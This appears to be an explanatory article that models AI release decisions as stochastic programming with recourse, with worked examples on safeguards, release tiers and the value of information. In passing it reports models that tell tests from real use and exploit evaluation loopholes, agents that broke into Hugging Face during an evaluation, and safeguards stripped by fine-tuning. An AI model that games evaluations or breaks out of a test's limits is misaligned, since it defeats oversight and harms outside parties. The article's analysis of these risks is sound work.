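# Staged deployment with recourse as a formal model of safe AI rollout

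## Releasing an AI model before its harms are known

Staged deployment with recourse describes how a developer releases an AI model before anyone knows its harms. The developer decides who gets the model and with what protections, watches what happens, and corrects the release if it still can. In stochastic programming, the mathematics of optimal decisions under uncertainty, this correction is called "recourse". The field has methods for choosing the first decision while accounting for later corrections.

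Whenever a company finishes training a capable model, it must decide how to release it before its harms are known. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, by two weeks. During the delay, selected security partners had access to the model while the company tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai also conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public. It had to choose the length of the delay and the partners before it knew what attackers would do with the model.

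More testing would have helped only up to a point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, reports that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Some harms also become possible only after testing. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that users can connect a released model to new tools, or wrap it in software that lets it act by itself, giving it abilities its developer never tested.

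A developer that withholds a model also forgoes the benefits of its use. Anthropic gave a group of outside organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could scan their own code, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that they found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

### Release tiers and what each leaves correctable

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues list seven. Four tiers are enough for discussing correction after release, which depends mostly on who can access the model and whether anyone outside the company has a copy.

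| Release tier | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and systems | All use, if it keeps records | It can patch or stop the model at will |
| Selected partners | Vetted organisations | Partners' use, if it hosts the model itself | It can patch, restrict or end access, unless partners hold copies |
| Hosted access | The public, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Requests and outputs, but little of what happens afterwards | It can patch for everyone at once, restrict, suspend or withdraw |
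| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Indirect signs only | Nothing, for copies that people already have |

Internal use is the safe row of the table for correction, but only the developer sees what goes on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore includes among its research goals infrastructure that would alert outside authorities when internal deployments cross regulatory thresholds. The safety of internal use also depends on nobody stealing the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Even if nobody had decided to release the model, a theft would move it from the top of the table to something like the bottom.

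Anthropic used a partner tier in Project Glasswing, which began with roughly 50 partners and then added about 150 organisations. Each added organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The partner tier is a stronger safeguard when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can then revoke access. A developer that lets partners download the weights has to rely on their discretion. Solaiman calls this kind of gating unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer cannot fully monitor them.

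Once the public can use a model, hosted access gives the developer the widest choice of corrections. O'Brien and colleagues sort these into five groups: blocking particular users, capping how often people can call the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. A developer can combine them, for instance by cutting off everyone except hospitals and emergency services while it works on a fix. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places this between ordinary hosted access and open weights, because it allows more misuse than plain querying but the company can still monitor customers and revoke their access.

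A developer can shut down a hosted model very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and that the company must disable both models for all its customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed the shutdown a day later. American customers also lost access to the models, although the order did not target them.

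Using that switch also tends to become more disruptive over time. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate longer before withdrawing a model that thousands of applications rely on. A shutdown also only prevents further use, so an attacker who has already obtained a working exploit keeps it.

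*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Z.ai, which itself releases open models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Websites that host the files can delete them, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a real obstacle for casual users. A determined user, however, will find a copy or already have one. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Other people have to take most of the remaining measures, such as patching the software that the model can attack.

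### Misuse, misbehaviour and the two jobs of safeguards

Misuse is harm from what users do with a model, while misbehaviour is harm from what the model does against its developer's or user's intentions. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunctions, and add a third category of systemic risks, such as labour market disruption, which a single developer could do little about by patching its product.

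The risk of misuse depends heavily on the access tier, because wider access lets in more people who might do harm. But a model can misbehave without any outside user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the evaluator METR reported that August. Keeping a model in-house is therefore only a partial defence against misbehaviour, though it does make the model easier to shut down.

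Whether open weights make misbehaviour worse is less clear. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right about how often it happens, but their framework also describes two ways ordinary accidents get harder to correct. Users can weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on harmless data, and a flaw in a popular open model spreads to many products that no one can fix all at once.

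Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a released model. Some prevent harm, such as refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Others, such as usage logs, identity checks and a tested emergency plan, prevent little harm by themselves but let the developer notice harm and act on it. O'Brien and colleagues include many non-technical measures in this second group, including deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, writing the possibility of a shutdown into customers' contracts, and arranging fallback systems for customers whose work is critical to safety. A developer that has done none of this may have very little practical recourse, even if it hosts the model itself.

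Relying on prevention alone is risky. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised tests in which sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. But most tools for correction run on the developer's own servers, so the developer loses them by publishing the weights. After that, Tse and colleagues write, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, and further training can undo it. They have more confidence in removing dangerous material from the training data. The choice of tier therefore determines which safeguards are worth adopting.

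Preventive safeguards can even hinder efforts to correct harm. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in at the company, guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used an earlier Z.ai model instead.

### First-stage decisions, scenarios and recourse

A newspaper seller faces a small version of the same problem in an example from *Multiple stage stochastic linear programming with multiple objectives* (Hamel and Löhne, 2024). She sells two newspapers and can carry 200 copies. She must buy her stock in the morning, before she knows how many people will want each paper. Her purchase is the *first-stage decision*, a choice she makes before the uncertainty resolves. Each possible level of demand is a *scenario*. In the evening she returns unsold copies to the publisher for whatever it will pay. This is her *recourse*, the corrective action she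 takes after seeing what happened.

The two newspapers differ in how well she can correct a mistake. The *Brunico Times* costs her €2 and sells for €5, and the publisher takes back unsold copies at the full €2. The *Jena Post* costs her €3 and sells for €5.50, but she gets only €1 for each returned copy. She therefore loses nothing on an unsold *Times* and €2 on an unsold *Post*.

How much the ability to undo a choice is worth depends on how likely one is to need it. In the example, if she cares only about average profit, she should carry 100 copies of each paper rather than fill her bag with as many copies of the *Times* as she might sell. On one day 150 people wanted the *Times* and on the next only 100, while 200 wanted the *Post* on both days. With 150 copies of the *Times* and 50 of the *Post*, she makes €575 on the good day and €425 on the bad one, an average of €500. With 100 of each,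 she makes €550 on both days. The *Post* is hard to return, but she will sell every copy she carries.

An AI developer's first-stage decision is the release tier and the initial level of safeguards. Scenarios might include criminals finding the model barely more useful than what they already have, or an easy way around its refusals spreading within a week. Recourse is patching, restricting or withdrawing the model, and its cost includes the engineering work and the harm people suffer before the fix takes effect. A developer can't withdraw open weights once they are published, so releasing them is tolerable only if it has good grounds to think it will never need to. Thinking Machines made roughly this argument when it published the weights of its Inkling models. After deliberately removing their refusals, it found no material risk beyond that of open models already in circulation.

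George Dantzig and Martin Beale independently introduced *recourse* models in 1955, according to Hamel and Löhne. These models are useful because they don't let the planner use hindsight. *Model Criticism via Stochastic Optimization* (2026) contrasts a "here-and-now" decision, which someone must make before observing the relevant facts, with a "wait-and-see" decision, which can depend on them. A two-stage model with recourse has one here-and-now decision, followed by a separate correction for each scenario. The planner looks for the here-and-now decision with the best expected result, assuming they will make the best available correction afterwards.

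Hamel and Löhne add that flexibility is useful because preferences can change even when no new facts emerge. Their seller cares about both her profit and her working hours, and she may weigh them differently by the afternoon. A developer balancing wide access against security could also change its priorities, and would then benefit from a release it can still alter.

### How much to build before observing

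Nobody seems to have published a model of AI release under the name of stochastic programming with recourse. The closest match in wording is an engineering paper, *Optimizing Flexible Complex Systems with Coupled and Co-Evolving Subsystems under Operational Uncertainties* (2025), which treats "staged deployment" as a two-stage problem in which designers choose some capacity now and make a further capacity decision once they know the demand. Applying this to AI requires combining the mathematics from operations research, the treatment of irreversible choices from economics, and the facts about what developers can correct from work on AI governance and security. The fit is imperfect, partly because the engineering version starts from a finite list of scenarios and no one has an agreed list for the misuse of a new AI model.

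The assembled model can add a quantity to current advice, which mostly gives only a direction. Tse and colleagues want developers to set a lower bar for dangerous capabilities when they plan to publish weights, but do not say how much lower. Thinking Machines proposes choosing, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports, but admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify the next step or how uncertainty should affect that step.

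A developer must decide how much safeguarding to build before it observes any harm, given what it will be able to fix later. It may well need more safeguards if the release is irreversible, but not in every case. If attackers can strip the safeguards from published weights, extra spending on them achieves little, and the money might do more good in a narrower release.

General theorems come first because they show what follows from irreversibility and later learning alone. Mathematical models built for AI come next, and their results depend on estimated numbers. Experiments on safeguards and the record of actual releases follow because they test whether developers can make the corrections that the theorems and models assume are possible.

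## The two-stage program and a worked release decision

Operations researchers have a standard form for problems like the newspaper seller's. If we write a release decision in that form, we can calculate how much safeguarding a developer should build first and how that amount changes when later corrections cost more.

### The program and its symbols

Birge and Louveaux (2011), in *Introduction to Stochastic Programming*, a graduate textbook, write the linear version as one problem inside another. The outer problem is:

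minimise c·x + E[Q(x, ξ)], subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0

Here Q(x, ξ) is the lowest cost in the inner problem:

minimise q·y, subject to Tx + Wy = h and y ≥ 0

| Symbol | General meaning | In an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| x | The first-stage decision | The release tier and the initial safeguards |
| c | The cost of each unit of x | The cost of building a safeguard before release |
| A, b | Limits on x | The budget, the staff, the launch date |
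| ξ | The uncertain facts; each possible value is a scenario | How severe misuse or misbehaviour turns out to be |
| h | What the scenario requires | The safeguarding that the model turns out to need |
| T | How far x meets the requirement | How well the initial safeguards work in that scenario |
| y | The recourse | Patches, restrictions, withdrawal |
| W | How far y closes the remaining gap | How well those corrections work |
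| q | The cost of each unit of y | The recourse cost, including harm before the fix works |
| Q(x, ξ) | The cost of the cheapest adequate correction | The later bill for release x in scenario ξ |
| E | The average over scenarios, weighted by probability | The same |

The two-stage program is easiest to read from the inside out. For a fixed release x and scenario ξ, the inner problem is to find the lowest-cost correction that closes the gap between what the scenario requires and what the release already provides. The outer problem is to choose the x that minimizes its upfront cost plus the average correction cost across all scenarios. Release tiers are items on a short list rather than quantities, but this causes little trouble because a planner can solve the problem once for each tier, subtract that tier's benefits, and compare the results.

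Each scenario has its own y, but all of them share one x. Operations researchers call this restriction nonanticipativity. In *Lectures on Stochastic Programming*, Shapiro (2009) shows its effect by giving each of K scenarios its own first decision, x₁ to x_K, and then requiring these decisions to be equal. Without that requirement, the problem splits into K separate problems, and the planner in each one already knows the future.

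A developer can make the best decision available at the time and still build too little for the scenario that occurs. People easily forget the requirement when they judge a release afterwards. They work out what would have been best for that one scenario and blame the developer for doing something else.

### What publishing the weights takes away

The first decision can also change which corrections are available. *Topics in Stochastic Programming* (Shapiro, 2021) uses a more general notation that includes this dependence. The inner problem is to minimise g(x, y, ξ) over all corrections y in G(x, ξ), where g is the cost and G(x, ξ) is the set of corrections available in scenario ξ after choosing x.

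For a hosted model, G contains every correction that O'Brien and colleagues list. Publishing the weights reduces G to little more than voluntary updates and warnings.

The minimum over a subset is never lower than the minimum over the full set. So if a hosting developer could do everything a publishing developer could, at no greater cost, its later correction costs would be no higher in any scenario, regardless of the scenarios' probabilities. The premise is close to true, since a hosting developer can always publish later, but not entirely true, because publication also lets outsiders help with corrections, as when Hugging Face used an open model to investigate its break-in. The argument also covers only the cost of correction, so publishing the weights could still be better overall because of its benefits.

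If no adequate correction exists, G is empty and the correction cost is infinite by convention. Shapiro points out that this convention is severe. Suppose the chance of such a scenario is one in a million. A planner who tests a release against a few thousand simulated scenarios will probably never encounter it, but the expected cost is still infinite, which rules out the release.

Most applied work avoids this by assuming *relatively complete recourse*, which means that every permitted first decision leaves at least one workable correction in every scenario. Birge and Louveaux note that modellers often ensure this by assuming a stronger form of it. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues, 2026) does so for flood protection at 3,752 Texas hospitals and nursing homes. Planners choose how high to build flood walls before they know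 where storms will strike, and after a flood the affected hospitals evacuate their patients to others with free beds. In case the beds run out, the model includes a fictitious destination with plenty of room and a prohibitive transport cost, on the grounds that one can always drive patients further away.

The same device works for open weights if one assumes that society can always correct the harm somehow, at a very high cost, for example by replacing vulnerable software everywhere. This is a substantive assumption about the world. Anyone who thinks a model could cause harm that no later effort could correct should reject this assumption, along with any release that leaves a positive chance of such harm.

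### An illustration with three release tiers

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real AI model. Suppose a model will turn out to need D units of safeguarding, where a unit might be an extra filter or another round of refusal training, and every value of D from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The developer builds s units before release at a cost of 1 each. If D is larger than s, the developer must make up the shortfall at a cost of q per unit, which includes the harm people suffer in the meantime. If D is smaller than s, the spare units are wasted.

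Let q be 1.25 for selected partners, where the developer knows every user and can reach them quickly. Let q be 2 for hosted access and 20 for open weights.

The chance of a shortfall is (100 − s)/100, and when there is one its average size is (100 − s)/2. Multiplying these gives the expected shortfall, so the expected total cost is:

C(s) = s + q(100 − s)²/200

To find the best s, consider one more unit. It costs 1 for certain, and it saves q if the developer turns out to need it, which happens with probability P(D > s). The developer should keep building as long as q × P(D > s) is more than 1. It therefore stops at the level s* where

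P(D ≤ s*) = 1 − 1/q

With D uniform from 0 to 100, this gives s* = 100 − 100/q and a minimum cost of C(s*) = 100 − 50/q.

The rule does not require a uniform distribution. Birge and Louveaux derive it for a news vendor who buys papers at price c, sells them at q and returns leftovers at r. She should stock enough papers to meet all demand with probability (q − c)/(q − r), which is 1 − 1/q when c is 1 and r is 0. Shapiro's 2009 lectures give a closer match, in which a company can reorder late at a higher price.

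| | Selected partners | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse cost q | 1.25 | 2 | 20 |
| Units to build first | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Chance of needing a correction | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| Expected cost of corrections | 40 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Expected total cost | 60 | 75 | 97.5 |
| Expected value of perfect information (EVPI) | 10 | 25 | 47.5 |
| Value of the stochastic solution (VSS) | 5.625 | 0 | 202.5 |

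The developer prepares less when recourse is cheap. In the partner tier, it builds only 20 units in advance and expects to need a correction in four scenarios out of five. Building more would waste money, because the developer may never need the extra units and can add them later for only a quarter more per unit. With open weights, it builds 95 units in advance and hopes not to need any correction.

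An open release costs 22.5 more than hosted access (97.5 against 75), so it is worthwhile only if it brings at least 22.5 more in benefits. This comparison keeps D the same in every tier to isolate the effect of recourse, but vetted partners would probably misuse a model less than the public. If they needed at most 50 units rather than 100, the partner tier would cost 30 instead of 60.

Giving up nearly all control adds only 22.5 to the total cost, and the increase stays small even if the cost of later corrections becomes prohibitive. As q grows, the total cost of an open release approaches 100 but never exceeds it, because the developer can put complete protection in place beforehand at a cost of 100. That protection depends on D having a known maximum and on the safeguards still working after release, and both assumptions look doubtful for open weights.

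### What it is worth to know, and what it costs to average

The *expected value of perfect information* is the most a planner should pay to learn the scenario before deciding. A developer that knew D would build exactly D units, at an average cost of 50. Without knowing D, its expected cost is higher by 50 − 50/q, which gives the 10, 25 and 47.5 in the table.

These figures are upper limits on the value of testing before release. Real tests are worth less because they reveal D only partly, and less still when models can detect the tests. The ranking is still useful. The same perfect test would be worth nearly five times as much before an open release as before a partner release, because a developer can correct a partner release more easily and so loses less by learning D late.

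The *value of the stochastic solution*, the subject of Birge's *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs* (1982), measures the cost of a common shortcut: replacing the uncertain quantity with its average and planning as if that were certain. Here the average of D is 50. A developer that takes the shortcut builds 50 units in every tier, and its true expected cost is 50 + 12.5q. Subtracting the minimum cost gives:

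VSS = 12.5(q − 2)²/q

For hosted access this is zero. The right amount at q = 2 is the median of D, which equals the mean for a uniform distribution, so the shortcut gives the right answer by coincidence. In the partner tier the developer builds 30 units too many and loses 5.625, which it could probably tolerate.

With open weights, the shortcut leads the developer to build 50 units when it should have built 95, so it falls short in half of all scenarios. The expected shortfall is 12.5 units at 20 each, which adds 250 to the 50 it has already spent. The total of 300 is more than three times the minimum. Scenarios milder than average don't offset this, because unneeded units save nothing.

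The loss can also occur in less extreme cases. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, describes a gas company that must decide how much to store before a winter that may be normal, cold or very cold. If the company plans for average demand and prices, it stores 143.33 units and expects to pay $1,360. That budget is too low, because the plan costs $1,479.44 on average over the three possible winters. Storing only 100 units and buying more if the winter turns cold costs $1,400 on average, so the VSS is $79.44.

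Birge and Louveaux prove that EVPI and VSS are never negative, but one can be large while the other is zero. Greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily make planning for the average case more dangerous. In one of their small examples, the variance of the uncertain quantity more than doubles and EVPI triples from 2/3 to 2, but VSS falls from 1 to 0. A developer therefore can't conclude that planning for the average case is a mistake just because it is very uncertain about misuse. It has to consider the consequences of guessing too low and too high.

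### Paying for the capacity to correct

So far we have treated q as fixed for each tier, but a developer can also spend money to lower it. Suppose better monitoring would let a hosting developer spot abuse sooner, lowering q from 2 to 1.25. The minimum cost would fall from 75 to 60, so the monitoring is worth up to 15. If the developer still builds 50 units in advance, it saves only 9.375. The other 5.625 comes from building less in advance.

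*Optimizing Flexible Complex Systems with Coupled and Co-Evolving Subsystems under Operational Uncertainties* gives a physical example of such spending. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Tower in Chicago opened in 1997 with 33 storeys, but its builders had put in extra steel and lift shafts so that they could add more. In 2010, after demand for offices had grown, it reached 57. The 33-storey building had no use for the extra steel. Like that steel, a developer's usage logs and shutdown plan are valuable because they make later work cheaper.

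If the developer has built the right amount in each case, halving q in this example is worth 50/q, which is 25 for hosted access and 2.5 for open weights. So the capacity to correct is worth most where correction is already fairly practical, and a developer that publishes weights should put most of its effort into what it does beforehand. But if that developer has built only 50 units, halving q from 20 to 10 saves 125, because it has many more shortfalls to correct.

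Relying on cheap recourse is risky because recourse may turn out to be expensive. A developer that builds 20 units because it expects q to be 1.25 will pay 84 on average if q is actually 2, compared with 75 if it had known. If the weights leak and q is actually 20, it will pay 660 on average.

The calculation can include the risk of theft. An exercise in Birge and Louveaux shows that when prices are uncertain but independent of demand, the news vendor can use average prices. Suppose a hosting developer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights soon after launch, which would raise q from 2 to 20. Its average q is then 2.9, so it should build about 66 units instead of 50, and its expected cost rises from 75 to 82.8. Security that removed the risk of theft would be worth up to 7.8. This is probably an underestimate, because thieves would most want the models that need the most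 safeguarding, so q and D would not be independent.

### More than two stages

Real releases often have more than two stages. Z.ai, for example, gave GLM-5.3 to security partners before publishing its weights. *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming* (Wang, Cevik and Bodur, 2020) sets out the general version with T stages. At each stage t, the planner observes new facts and then chooses x_t, aiming to minimise the expected total cost across all stages.

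Nonanticipativity now applies at every stage, so x_t may depend only on what has been observed up to stage t. The options at each stage also depend on the previous stage's choice, so publishing weights at stage 2 removes corrections from the options at stage 3 onward.

The solution is a *policy*, a rule for what to do after each possible history. Birge and Louveaux give the example of a parent who has $55,000 and wants $80,000 for university fees in 15 years. The parent can move money between shares and bonds every five years. Under the best policy, the parent starts with $41,500 in shares, then moves almost everything into shares if the first five years go well, or more into bonds if they go badly. This policy reaches the target in 87.5% of scenarios. A plan based on average returns keeps everything in shares throughout and reaches the target half the time.

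The safeguard example shows what a partner stage could be worth to a developer that intends to publish. If the developer publishes immediately, its expected cost is 97.5. If it first builds 20 units, releases the model to partners, learns D from their experience, and makes up any shortfall at 1.25 per unit before publishing, its expected cost is 60. The partner stage saves 37.5, so the developer should accept it if the delay costs less than that in lost benefits. That saving is a best case, since a small group of vetted partners may never try what criminals will try, and how much a developer learns can depend on how widely it releases.

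Over many periods, the best policy for safeguards might be simple. Shapiro's 2009 lectures show that a shop facing independent demand in each period should set a target stock level for each period, order up to the target when stock is below it, and otherwise order nothing. A developer could similarly set a target level of safeguards and restore them to it as new jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals) weaken them. The shop's policy may not be the best one here, though, because attackers copy jailbreaks that have worked before, so jailbreaks are not independent of each other.

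Planners don't have to commit to the whole policy in advance. Wang and colleagues note that only the first-stage decision can be carried out as calculated. In practice, planners make that decision, see what happens, and solve the problem again with the new facts. A developer's plans for stage 3 therefore matter mainly because they affect what it does today.

### Testing the assumptions

The example treats the distribution of D as known. Wang and colleagues call this the fundamental assumption of stochastic programming and complain that applied work usually glosses over it. To test how much the assumption matters, they compared forecasting methods in a production-planning problem with real demand records. Replacing a simple method with a better one narrowed the gap between actual cost and the cost under perfect information by 16% on average. A developer with a new kind of model has no comparable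 records. Shapiro also notes that some uncertainty may not be probabilistic at all.

Suppose the developer believes that D is at most 100, when in fact it is equally likely to be anything up to 200. If it has built the amounts in the table, its expected cost is higher than if it had known the true range, by 1.25 in the partner tier, 12.5 with hosted access and 451.25 with open weights. Recourse thus also protects against errors in the model itself. Open weights also require a harder estimate, because the developer needs to know the level that D stays within 95% of the time, while for hosted access it needs only the median. Extreme levels are much harder to estimate because few past cases reach them. Preparing only for the worst case would avoid the need for probabilities but would mean building 100 units in every tier.

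Costs are unlikely to be linear either. If any correction at all brings a fixed cost of 20, perhaps because customers' products break when the developer withdraws a feature, the right amount of safeguards for hosted access rises from 50 to 60. If instead severe scenarios are harder to correct, so that q climbs steadily from 1 when D is 0 to 3 when D is 100, the right amount is about 62, even though q still averages 2. Excess safeguards can lower the right amount, because a filter that nobody needed may still block legitimate users. If each surplus unit does 0.5 of damage, the hosting developer should build only 40 units, while the open-weights developer should still build about 93.

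The assumption that money can express the harm is more troubling, because q adds engineers' wages and people's injuries together. Toplu-Tutay and colleagues use two separate objectives: expected economic loss, and an index of disrupted care that gives more weight to socially vulnerable areas. They minimise the first while limiting the second, then tighten the limit step by step. They found that minimising economic loss alone could systematically give less protection to hospitals in vulnerable areas, and that a moderate shift towards the second objective greatly reduced disruption for a small extra cost.

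The safeguard example behaves the same way. With hosted access and 50 units, the expected shortfall is 12.5. Increasing the 50 units to about 65 halves the shortfall and raises the expected total cost by 2.1, or less than 3%. Total cost barely changes near its minimum, so a developer that is unsure how to price injuries can err on the side of caution.

Finally, the example assumes that fixes work. If each attempt to patch a hosted model succeeds half the time and the developer has to keep trying until one works, the effective q doubles to 4. The developer should then prepare by building 75 units, for a total expected cost of 87.5.

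For open weights, the bigger worry is whether the initial safeguards survive. Suppose each unit keeps only half its effect once users can modify the model. The developer then has to build 180 units to get the protection of 90, and its expected cost is 190. An open release now needs 115 more in benefits than hosted access, instead of 22.5. If a tenth of the effect survives, the expected cost is 750. At a twentieth or less, the developer does best to build none, because a unit that costs 1 can save at most 20 × 1/20 = 1. The expected cost of publishing is then 1,000. In this example, the fraction that survives affects the decision far more than the exact value of q, and experimenters have tested how much survives by attacking published models.

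## General theorems on irreversible choices and later learning

The safeguard example gave exact answers only because it assumed exact numbers. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what can be concluded without them. They ask whether expecting to learn more later is a reason to be more cautious now about a choice that can't be undone. Their early answer was yes, but they later found that it depends on exactly what can't be undone, and sometimes on how much people dislike risk.

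### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, writes that Henry spent the 1970s combining theory with detailed case studies of environmental decisions.

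The two papers reached much the same result. A planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages, and so ignores what she will learn later, makes irreversible choices too often, even if she is risk-neutral (cares only about the average outcome). Expecting better information makes it optimal to commit less today, which economists call the *irreversibility effect*. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for it in subjects' choices, so people seem to behave this way in practice.

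The effect is easy to reproduce for an AI release. Suppose a model brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods while people can use it. There is a 15% chance that it also does harm of 5 in each period, and the developer learns after period one whether it is harmful. Benefits count equally in both periods.

| Plan | Value if harmless (85%) | Value if harmful (15%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
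| Publish the weights now | 2 | −8 | 0.50 |
| Wait, then publish if harmless | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Host now, withdraw if harmful | 2 | −4 | 1.10 |

On average, one period of use is worth 1 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.25. A developer that ignored learning would publish at once, because two periods at 0.25 are better than one. But waiting is worth more, because the developer then publishes only if the model is harmless.

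*Quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before the choice must be made. The OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here, it is the difference between the value of waiting with the news and without it. A developer that waits but gets no news would publish in period two anyway, for an expected value of 0.25. With news, the expected value is 0.85. The quasi-option value is therefore 0.60, which equals the 15% chance of avoiding a net loss multiplied by the size of that loss, 4.

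By waiting, the developer also gives up the 0.25 it could have had in period one, so the net gain over publishing at once is only 0.35. This is the value of information in the whole decision, which people sometimes confuse with the quasi-option value of 0.60. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the two are distinct, although one bounds the other. In an all-or-nothing choice like this one, quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information, because it leaves out what the developer gives up by waiting. A developer deciding whether to delay should compare 0.60 with 0.25. If it cannot host the model and wants to know how much to spend on the research that will produce the news, it should use 0.35.

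Hosting does better than waiting because the developer collects the first period's 0.25 and keeps the right to withdraw. If the chance of harm is above 20%, however, a period of use has negative expected value, so the developer should wait even if it could host. Below about 11%, publishing at once is better than waiting, though hosting is still better than both.

The example generously assumes that every tier brings equal benefits and that learning is perfect. Open weights may well bring larger benefits, since people can adapt them and run them privately. But a developer could host the model first and publish it once it proved harmless. Publishing immediately would be best only if open weights brought benefits of more than about 1.52 per period, compared with 1 for hosted access.

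Learning is rarely perfect either. Suppose period one exposes a harmful model with probability d and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 0.25 + 0.60d, which is better than publishing at once only if d is above about 42%. A developer that delays for a few weeks and is unlikely to find anything mostly loses the benefits of publishing sooner.

Another, less visible assumption is that the news arrives whether or not anyone is using the model. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and point out that Arrow and Fisher's result was about this case. If the harm shows up only in use, a developer that withholds the model learns nothing, and waiting is worth 0.25, half as much as publishing. Some models of AI adoption drop the assumption of independent learning.

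### Epstein's condition

Many decisions are matters of degree. A developer can admit ten partners or a hundred, or publish a small version of a model before the large one. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found a general test for such choices.

In Epstein's model, someone chooses an amount x now, then receives a signal about the state of the world and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They then make another choice, and x may limit their options. Epstein compares two situations that begin with the same uncertainty but differ in how informative the signal will be. One signal counts as more informative than another only if everyone, whatever their aims, would do at least as well with it as with the other. This standard, due to the statistician David Blackwell, leaves many pairs of signals unranked.

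Write J(x, π) for the best expected payoff that is still available given x and beliefs π, where π lists the probability of each scenario. Write Jₓ for its marginal value, the change in J from a little more x. Assuming that J is smooth with diminishing returns in x, and that there is a single best choice, Epstein proves that:

- if Jₓ is concave in π, a more informative signal makes the best x smaller or leaves it unchanged;
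- if Jₓ is convex in π, a more informative signal makes the best x larger or leaves it unchanged;
- if Jₓ is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the signals.

Curvature matters because a better signal spreads beliefs out. After a perfect signal, a developer that now puts the chance of harm at 15% will put it at either 0% or 100%. The average of those later beliefs is still 15%, but spreading out the inputs to a function raises its average if the function is convex and lowers it if the function is concave. So if the marginal value of x is concave in beliefs, better information lowers the expected payoff from each extra unit of x, and the decision maker should choose less of it.

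The release example fits the concave case. Let x be the share of a model family that the developer publishes in period one, from 0 to 1. It can publish more later but can't take anything back. If it believes after the signal that the chance of harm is p, each unit of release is worth 1 − 5p in period two. When that is positive, the developer will publish everything in period two anyway, so early publication makes no difference to the second period's payoff. When it is negative, every unit already published does damage that the developer would like to stop. The marginal effect of early publication on period two is therefore:

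min(0, 1 − 5p)

This is zero up to p = 20% and then falls in a straight line, so it is concave. It is zero at the developer's current belief of 15%, so a developer that expected no news would expect no future loss from publishing early. With a perfect signal, it is zero 85% of the time and −4 the other 15%, for an average of −0.60. This average loss from committing early is again the quasi-option value.

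The kink in the line also determines which information matters. An evaluation that could move the developer's belief from 15% to either 11% or 19% gives no reason to wait, since the developer would publish after either result. Epstein finds the same thing in a model of a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back. The better the information she expects, the less farmland she should pave now, but only if some of the possible news would lead her to stop paving and some would not. Expecting to know more in six months is therefore a weak reason to delay if nobody can name a finding that would change the decision.

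Epstein also gives a case where irreversibility alone doesn't determine the best choice. Someone divides their wealth between spending now and saving, and expects to learn more about investment returns before the next decision. Spending is irreversible, but whether they should save more when better information is coming depends on their relative risk aversion, a measure of how much a person dislikes gambles over proportions of their wealth. A person with a value of 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their wealth, and anyone with a higher value would refuse it. For savers with constant relative risk aversion, Epstein shows that better information raises saving if this value is below 1, lowers saving if it is above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1. Information makes money more useful in the future, but it also makes savers better off on average, so they can afford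 to spend more today.

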